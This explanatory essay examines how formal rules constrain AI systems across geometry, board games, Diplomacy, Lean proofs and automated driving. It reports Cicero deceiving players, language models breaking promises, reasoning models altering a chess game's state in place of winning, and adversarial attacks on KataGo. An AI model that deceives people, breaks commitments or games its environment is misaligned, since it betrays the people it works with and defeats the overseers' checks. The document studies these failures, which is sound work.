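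The counterexamples exposed errors that experts had missed. Three experts reviewed 200 automatic translations, including those of the 43 Olympiad problems, and judged 157 faithful by majority vote. The system disproved 22 of the 157, mostly because they lacked conditions on the order of points or on degenerate figures such as the flat parallelogram. But this method can expose a mistranslation only if the resulting statement is false. The system found valid proofs for 17 of the 43 translations that the experts judged unfaithful. Lean correctly accepted each proof, but the theorem was not the one in the original problem, and only a comparison with the original wording could reveal that.

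## Board games and Diplomacy

Board games need no translation step, because their formal rules are the game. A program can check with certainty whether a move is legal, but people want more from a player than legal moves. AlphaGeometry's users want a correct proof, which its engine verifies, whereas the rules of chess determine only which moves are available and who has won at the end. Formal checks cover even less of what makes a good player in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, because its players also negotiate in free conversation that the rules don't regulate.

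### Exact rules in AlphaZero, learned rules in MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. In chess, it assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, most of them illegal in any given position. The program masks the illegal moves by setting their probabilities to zero, as the output layer of Ahmed and colleagues does, so it cannot play one however poor the network is.

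AlphaZero also uses exact rules to look ahead. During training, it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. AlphaZero uses the rules to determine the position after each simulated move and to recognize and score finished games. If the game is not over, the network estimates the result. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

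Its successor, MuZero, looks ahead without the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the exact simulator with a learned one. It represents a position as a hidden state, a set of numbers that need not correspond to any real board, and predicts how each possible move would change those numbers. The look-ahead can therefore consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate, though the network soon learns that illegal moves never occur in real games. The program still uses the exact rules to exclude illegal moves in the actual position, so it never plays one, and to determine the results of real games, from which the network learns.

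MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record on a suite of 57 Atari video games, although extra look-ahead stopped helping in those games after about 100 simulations per move, probably because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero therefore played board games well without exact rules inside its look-ahead, but it still needed an exact check to guarantee that the move it actually played was legal.

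AlphaZero is only modest evidence that such a check persists as systems become more general, since it covered three games and used a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Legal moves that lose

A program can follow the rules of Go perfectly and still play terribly, for example by choosing legal moves at random. A winning move also has an exact definition: the player can still win after it, whatever the opponent does. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for any program to apply that definition in full. Programs like AlphaZero search a tiny part of the tree, selected by a neural network. The exact rules ensure that every simulated position could arise in a real game, but not that the network evaluates it correctly.

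Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited this gap in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained programs solely to beat it. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and they lost to human amateurs.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The trick relied on a computer Go scoring convention under which a few stray stones lost KataGo the points for a large area. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead and remove them. So even in Go, the formal rules departed slightly from the game as people play it.

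Wang and colleagues responded with a symbolic constraint that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the outcome. This stopped the trick completely and weakened KataGo only slightly, since the constrained version still won about 46% of its games against the original. The constraint continued to hold when they trained a new attacker against this version, but it prevented only mistaken passes, and the attacker exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs.

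Later attempts to fix KataGo relied on training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

| Defense | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
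| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, and more look-ahead usually helped. The attacker that won 65% of its games when the program examined 4,096 positions won only 27% when the program examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. But new attackers took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the defended program.

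The attacker that won 91% of its games against KataGo exploited a rule, found in most versions of Go, that forbids moves repeating an earlier board position. It set up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because recapturing would have repeated a position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input that marked the forbidden moves, but this information did not ensure that its play would account for the rule's later consequences.

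Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go. They may well be right, but their results concern the network's judgment, which almost no symbolic rules constrained. The rules on legal moves held in all of these games, so the defeats are not evidence that symbolic constraints weaken.

### Orders and conversation in Diplomacy

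Diplomacy combines an open task, negotiation, with a closed one, choosing orders. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn, they first negotiate privately in pairs and may write whatever they like. They then simultaneously submit one order for each of their units, such as moving into Belgium or supporting another player's move there. The rules define every possible order and its result, but they don't require players to keep their promises.

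Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, handles the two parts with different components. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a planner that predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and then chooses Cicero's orders. The planner gives a language model an "intent", which consists of planned orders for Cicero and for the player Cicero is addressing. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model might ask Italy for support there. The planner recomputes the intent every time Cicero sends or receives a message.

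This design made honest messages more likely, because the intent contained the orders that Cicero currently planned to give. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the intent nor the board. But the intent contained Cicero's own planned orders only for the current turn. For later turns, a separate model predicted what a human player would be likely to do.

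Nor did earlier messages bind the final orders. The planner chose the orders *a* with the highest value of

expected value of *a* + λ × log(probability that a human would choose *a* after this conversation)

with λ set to 0.003. Suppose that, after a promise of support, the promised order is a hundred times likelier than a treacherous one. The promised order then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, and the planner prefers treachery if it raises the expected value by more than that. Like a training penalty, the second term can lose to a better score. The planner used a larger λ to predict the other players, so it expected them to act more consistently with their conversations than Cicero did.

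Cicero then passed each message through several filters:

- A group of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It caught 65% of them.
- A third estimated how a message would affect Cicero's prospects and blocked those that would hurt them, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. Experts preferred the messages it accepted to the ones it blocked 62% of the time.

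These filters are mostly learned estimates, unlike AlphaZero's exact mask, and the one meant to block contradictory messages missed about a third of them. The third filter also suppressed truthful messages that would have lost Cicero an advantage.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that the planner kept Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful".

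### How honest Cicero was

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this claim in *AI Deception* after examining the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Cicero made the agreement with Germany first, so a change of plan cannot explain the promise. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes after a technical failure and told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

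The girlfriend message is a failure of coverage because an intent consists of orders for units and cannot represent a claim about the player's private life. Comparing the message with the intent would therefore not reveal the falsehood. The promise to England did its damage by creating trust, so the deception would work even if every order Cicero gave were legal.

How often this happened is less clear. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that a bot was playing. Cicero won 20. They counted a commitment as broken when a player promised a specific order and did not give it. Cicero broke commitments to humans in 0.76% of its messages, while humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. Human players still suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, about twice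 the rate for messages from humans.

These figures are rough because only about half of the cases the automatic detector flagged were real, and it missed false offers of alliance that named no particular move. The detector's errors show how little of the conversation a formal language captured. When annotators translated 8,878 utterances from human games into a notation for moves and alliances, 4,412 had no such content and only 598 contained complete information. The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people, and the counts suggest that it broke specific promises less often than humans did.

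Cicero's strength came mainly from the closed part of the game. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers, while the most useful kind of messaging added about 0.2 compared with sending random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### Language models as negotiators

General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text clearly enough for a 24-billion-parameter model to complete matches reliably. Larger models played better. Negotiation did not always help. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 captured less territory when it could talk to its opponents, although more than 98% of the messages from every model tested matched its stated objectives.

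That consistency does not carry over to every game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models on six simpler games and found that each model broke its commitments anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the game. In one game about sharing a restaurant bill, two of the models broke more than 96% of their commitments. Usually, the model had described the breach in its private plan beforehand.

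*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest. It tested nine models in games where every move and payoff is exactly defined. The players first announce a move and then choose one. Software could easily reject any choice that doesn't match the announcement, but the experiment deliberately left the promises unenforced. Promises in Diplomacy are often too vague for such a check, but these were completely formal, and the models still broke them because no rule prohibited it.

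### When the player can reach the game itself

AlphaZero can affect a game only by submitting a move, and the surrounding program allows only legal ones. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues gave a chess task and general computer access to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) that some of the models changed the game's state instead of winning on the board. The rules of chess were just as complete in this setting, but they constrain a player only while the environment enforces them.

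The behavior also occurs outside chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in a range of environments for unintended actions that score well. In four pairs of open models, reasoning training raised the rate of such actions by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero. Such an instruction only encourages compliance, whereas AlphaZero's mask prevents the network from choosing illegal moves.

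## Mathematical proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It can express almost any branch of mathematics once someone has written the definitions, whereas AlphaGeometry's language covers only part of plane geometry. Because Lean is both broad and fully formal, it is a good test of whether breadth alone weakens a constraint. The problem of grounding symbols hardly arises, since a mathematical object has exactly the properties that follow from its definition.

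### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a type that specifies what counts as its proof, and a proof is a program of that type. People rarely write this program directly. Lean displays a goal and the available assumptions, and the user enters commands called tactics that simplify the goal. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes P and Q, another splits the goal into its two parts, and a third proves each part from the assumption. Lean turns these commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic.

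*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that users don't have to trust the tactics, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs that tactics produce. A language model can therefore suggest tactics as freely as AlphaGeometry's network suggests points.

However, the kernel guarantees only that a proof is valid for a particular formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the path from a problem in ordinary language to a published test score and finds mathematical certainty only in the kernel's check. People need other ways to check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, whether the original problem made sense, and whether the testing software reports the result correctly.

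Even the kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel wrongly accepted it. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that they issued a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. An independently written checker did not have the same bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), although a proof could exploit a different bug in each program. An earlier fault let a tactic report success on a proof that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by rewarding accepted proofs, relied on this fault. These failures of enforcement came from ordinary programming errors and had nothing to do with how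 much mathematics Lean can express.

### How AI systems search for proofs

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that competed alongside AlphaGeometry2, learned by trial and error in Lean. It combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The network suggests tactics, and Lean computes what remains to be proved after each one. At the 2024 Olympiad it handled the problems outside geometry, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. Increasing the search from 1,000 to 16,000 simulations raised its success rate only from 43% to 49% on a set of 100 mostly solved research problems and simpler test statements from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean.

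AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2026, adds a general language model to AlphaProof. It starts from a Lean file containing a theorem with its proof missing. The model drafts a sketch that divides the proof into smaller claims, calls AlphaProof to prove them, and breaks any claim AlphaProof can't prove into simpler ones. Other models rate the unfinished sketches, and the system builds on the most promising. In one example from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the system finished once it had proved all six claims in its sketch. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents edit only marked regions of the file. This precaution is sensible because the reasoning models in Bondarenko's chess experiment altered the game when they had access to it.

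The problem in that example came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whose open questions the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

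General models soon did better with less specialized machinery. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492 conjectures, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. Access to Lean helps such models a great deal. On the 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 39% when it had to write each proof in one attempt and 68% when it could use Lean while working on it. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66%.

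These models also write essays and answer questions about cooking, but the Lean kernel checks their proofs by the same rules it applies to AlphaProof's. The check has stayed equally strict even though the networks proposing the proofs have become far more general.

The problems also vary greatly in difficulty, so the number solved is a poor measure of how far the systems have come. For a benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group, Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of that caliber.

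### Proofs of major results

By late 2026, AI systems had produced Lean proofs of some of the best-known results in mathematics. The table shows where each formal statement came from, because Lean's kernel cannot check whether a statement correctly expresses the intended result.

| Result | What the proof establishes | The formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | A counterexample to a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses | Already in *Formal Conjectures* |
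| Hopf problem | The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Already in *Formal Conjectures* |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Solutions can break down in finite time | Taken from *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical and notational changes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A formal version of a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 | Matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
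| Riemann hypothesis | A prediction from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers is true | Checked by Lean and Mathlib experts after the proof appeared |

The proofs are often far too long for anyone to read. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean for that theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, and released about 17 million lines of code that he had produced with Claude. The nonprofit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

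The kernel could check those 17 million lines, but people had to judge whether the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the Lean and Mathlib organizations examined this question as well as the logic. They could refer to a human-written version because the problem is famous enough that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already defined the zeta function for Mathlib and stated the hypothesis formally.

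Lean's coverage is wide but incomplete. In late 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib still lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal, and Mathlib included a definition of the curves but not of either quantity. Gaps in Mathlib also limit which problems *Formal Conjectures* can include, so its contributors have written 251 files of definitions and basic results missing from Mathlib. As with AlphaGeometry, experts can fill such gaps by extending the language.

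Mathematicians also want a proof to have qualities that no one has formalized. Jiang and colleagues note that acceptance by the kernel does not make a result new or important. Acceptance establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it does not explain why the theorem is true. Nobody has yet published a readable explanation of the Riemann proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it recognizes a solution.

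### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows how a formal statement can go wrong, using a standard theorem of analysis as its example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. The paper gives three plausible Lean translations, which state the following.

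| | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty; f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | The intended theorem |
| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | Same as A | False |
| C | Same as A | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial |

Version B fails because the empty set is compact but has no point where a function could attain a maximum. Version C swaps "there is" and "for every", so each y can have its own x, whereas in A a single x has to work for every y. Choosing x = y proves C without compactness or continuity, since f(y) ≤ f(y).

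Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. It will also accept a proof of C, with no sign that the theorem has lost its content. A team that keeps only the translations a prover can prove would discard B but keep C. B is also the most literal translation, because the English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it.

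### How often the statement is wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test provers. Several collections have competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 entries, many of them duplicates. The team wrote static checkers, which are programs that scan each statement for known hazards. Some search for concrete values that disprove a theorem, or for assumptions that no object can satisfy, so that the theorem holds but applies to nothing. Others flag arithmetic that works differently in Lean than in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, division by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 equals zero in the natural numbers, so a formula can look right but mean something else.

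The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about code that might be harmless, and in one collection a language model dismissed about a third of the warnings as false alarms. The paper counts 398 findings as certified by machine (399 in one passage). Half of those, 199, concern the use of axioms in one collection, ProverBench. An axiom asserts a claim without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving the claim. Another 79 findings across the 13 variants are counterexamples.

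One statement can trigger several checkers, and the same problem can appear in several variants, so none of these figures is an error rate. The checkers cannot compare a statement with the original English, so they would pass version C of the maximum theorem.

Faulty statements can push test scores in either direction. The team took 20 problems that had certified faults and were unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead, and the provers' scores fell when the team replaced the weakened statements in the ProofNet collection with corrected ones. The experiment with 20 problems shows that faults can lower scores, but it is too small to show how far published scores are off.

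An audit of the 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. The known faults could therefore inflate a system's score by at most 3 percentage points, so they do not account for most of Claude Opus 5's 68%.

People wrote many of the statements in these collections and reviewed others. Automatic translation seems to do somewhat worse on advanced material. In a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, a leading model changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it translated from graduate-level analysis. They do not name the model, and newer ones may do better, but that error rate would be serious for anyone who relied on the proofs without reading the theorems.

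### The easier version of Problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a proving system made by the company Harmonic, on Erdős Problem 124. Aristotle found a proof on its own, and Lean accepted it. The problem had been open for about 30 years, and news of the solution spread quickly on social media.

The Lean community discussed the claim in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn opened in 2025. Buzzard asked for someone familiar with Erdős's problems to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Bloom replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three coauthors, and the easier one in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier version, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. The argument was short enough that Bloom compared it to a competition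 problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a misformalization, but Bloom's account suggests it was more complicated. The proof settled a question that Erdős had written down in at least one place. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it, though he also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors may have overlooked it. The Lean file contained an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof never used it. The formal proof therefore worked, and the confusion came from the difference between the question printed in the 1997 collections and what mathematicians thought the problem was.

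### Catching a wrong statement

Some proposed remedies enforce the rules of proof more strictly. A tool called Comparator restricts the axioms a proof may use and forbids some unsafe tactics. Running a second, independently written kernel guards against bugs in the first, and the Collatz episode shows why this is useful. If a trusted version of the theorem already exists, software can also confirm that a new proof establishes exactly that theorem, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But all these checks depend on someone having first stated the theorem correctly.

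Searching for counterexamples helps with false statements, like version B. *Formal Conjectures* regularly has AlphaProof try to prove and disprove its entries, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof can also suggest a faulty statement, since a famous open problem should not be provable in a few lines. This clue becomes less useful as provers improve, because some open problems turn out to be easy for them. An easy proof of a textbook theorem raises no suspicion, because everyone expects a prover to prove it.

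Another remedy is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this on statements they deliberately altered. With the false-alarm rate held at 3%, back-translation caught 59% of the altered statements, while asking a language model to judge the match directly caught 63%. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea into a tool for undergraduates. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean, and clicking on a step shows how the system interpreted it. The tool also highlights ambiguous references and shows the meaning it assigned them. This lets someone who cannot read Lean notice a misreading, but language models translate in both directions, and a fluent translation back into English could hide an error in the Lean.

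Mohammad and Sheikh's own method caught 90% of the altered statements. It generates claims that should or should not follow from the English theorem, translates them into Lean and tests which ones follow from the formal statement. On 384 real machine translations, its verdicts agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other. Using it to choose among several translations cut the share of translations with errors from 19% to 10%.

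The method has a theoretical weakness, though. It defines a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to one that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two provable statements are logically equivalent, because each holds whatever else one assumes. By that definition, the trivial version C is a faithful translation of the maximum theorem. In practice, the test can still distinguish them because Lean has only 30 seconds per question, which is usually too little to prove a substantial theorem from scratch. A much stronger prover might therefore make the test worse.

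Researchers still measure the other remedies against human review. A reader can study a one-page statement even if the proof runs to millions of lines, but must also check the definitions it relies on. One definition in *Formal Conjectures* required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient of zero for each power above its highest, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The project now encourages contributors to prove small test statements about each new definition, and it has accumulated more than 2,000 of these statements.

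Every contribution to the project also needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They and other contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements so far, and in 87% of these the English was accurate but the translation was wrong. The 14 mismatches in the sample of 100 show that review still misses many errors. Experts in Shen's study likewise approved 22 false geometry translations. Language models can point reviewers to possible errors but can't replace them. In Ammanamanchi's tests on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but about three out of four of the errors it flagged weren't real.

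Review is hardest when the original question is unclear. Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the question needed extra conditions, which Bloom's website now includes. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with the first Erdős problem that an AI system is known to have solved on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. When Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof in January 2026, the published problem was vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. In such cases, Bloom works out the most sensible version of the question (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Because Erdős died in 1996, a reviewer can compare the Lean statement only with Bloom's interpretation.

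## Shields and safe-distance rules in automated driving

A self-driving car has to work out what is on the road from cameras and other sensors, usually with neural networks, whereas Lean's kernel receives a formal statement directly and AlphaZero always has the exact position of every piece. A formal driving rule therefore applies to the car's description of the road, which may be wrong. Because engineers can prove a great deal about the rules themselves, driving is a good test of how much strong enforcement achieves when grounding is uncertain.

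### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how software can compute a shield for a system that learns by trial and error. A shield has to plan ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper works through a simpler problem of the same kind, in which a 100-liter hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry. An open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

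The engineer begins by writing these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. Here G means "at every moment", X means "one second later", and the arrow means "implies":

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
- G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The first line keeps the water level within bounds. The second requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for the same time.

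The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. For the tank, it contains little more than the ranges of inflow and outflow. It leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which the system has to learn.

Software then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. Each second, the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the permitted ranges, and the controller chooses whether the valve is open. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

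Next, the software finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all the states that do not break the rule and repeatedly removes any from which the environment could force the system out of the set. Suppose the tank holds 97 liters and the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The tank has not overflowed, but the level could reach 101 liters, so the software removes this state.

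The finished shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 liters. A shield can give the learning system a list of permitted actions in advance, or it can replace the system's choice if necessary. Either way, it blocks an action only if taking it would let the environment force a violation.

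### What the proof assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system obeys the rule both during and after training, however badly it has learned its task. The proof assumes that the real environment behaves in a way the abstraction allows. In the game, any other behavior counts as a win for the controller, so the shield doesn't guard against it. Suppose a surge in water pressure pushes 3 liters per second through the valve. The shield, working as designed, lets the valve open at 93 liters, and the tank overflows within three seconds.

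In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. However, the shield received the car's true position from the simulator. In a test on the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the learning system saw only images of the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. The experiments therefore show that enforcement works when grounding is perfect.

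### A formal rule for following distance

The best-known formal rules for self-driving cars are Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They formalize one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. They cannot guarantee that it will avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it.

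The legal principle was difficult to translate accurately into formulas. A simple rule that holds the rear car responsible for any rear-end collision would wrongly blame it when the front car rolled backward down a hill into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wrote a separate definition for cars moving toward each other.

For two cars traveling in the same direction, the rule sets a minimum gap. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may speed up during that time, and then brakes only gently. The minimum gap is

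d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_gentle) − v_f² / (2 × b_hard)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_gentle or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_hard.

Suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the front car at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², gentle braking is 4 m/s² and hard braking is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 meters and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 26² / 8 = 84.5 meters to stop. The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 meters. The minimum gap is therefore

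12.75 + 84.5 − 25 = 72.25 meters

Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_gentle or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_hard and does not reverse. They also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the full set of rules, which also covers lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems, to confirm that the rule for travel along a lane prevents collisions, and then turned the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

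The proofs depend on how other people drive. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 meters, so the rear car needs a gap of 77.25 meters and may crash if it has left only 72.25. A higher value of b_hard would cover such cases but make every gap longer. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula would require the same gap behind a moving car as behind a stationary one, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

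The rules handle hidden dangers similarly. A car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody will step out from behind it faster than a set speed, because a car that prepared for every possibility could hardly move. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a child who runs out faster than that. This gap is deliberate, and the engineers can at least say what it excludes.

### A correct rule and a wrong speed

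Suppose the front car in the example is stationary, but the rear car's perception system estimates the front car's speed at 20 m/s. The formula still gives a minimum gap of 72.25 meters. A stationary car has no braking distance to subtract, so the true minimum is 97.25 meters. If the cars are 80 meters apart, the checker approves a gap that is 17.25 meters too short.

The rear car starts to respond only when the gap reaches 72.25 meters. If it then does the minimum the rule requires, it hits the stationary car at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 55 meters, but the rule does not require braking that hard. The arithmetic is correct and the car follows the result, so the failure is entirely in the grounding, as it is when Floridi's verified braking controller fails because the network misses a pedestrian.

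A more cautious rule can make some errors of this kind harmless. If the formula treated every car ahead as stationary, the mistaken speed would not matter, though the required gap in this example would be 25 meters longer. But if the network fails to detect the car at all, the formula has no gap to check.

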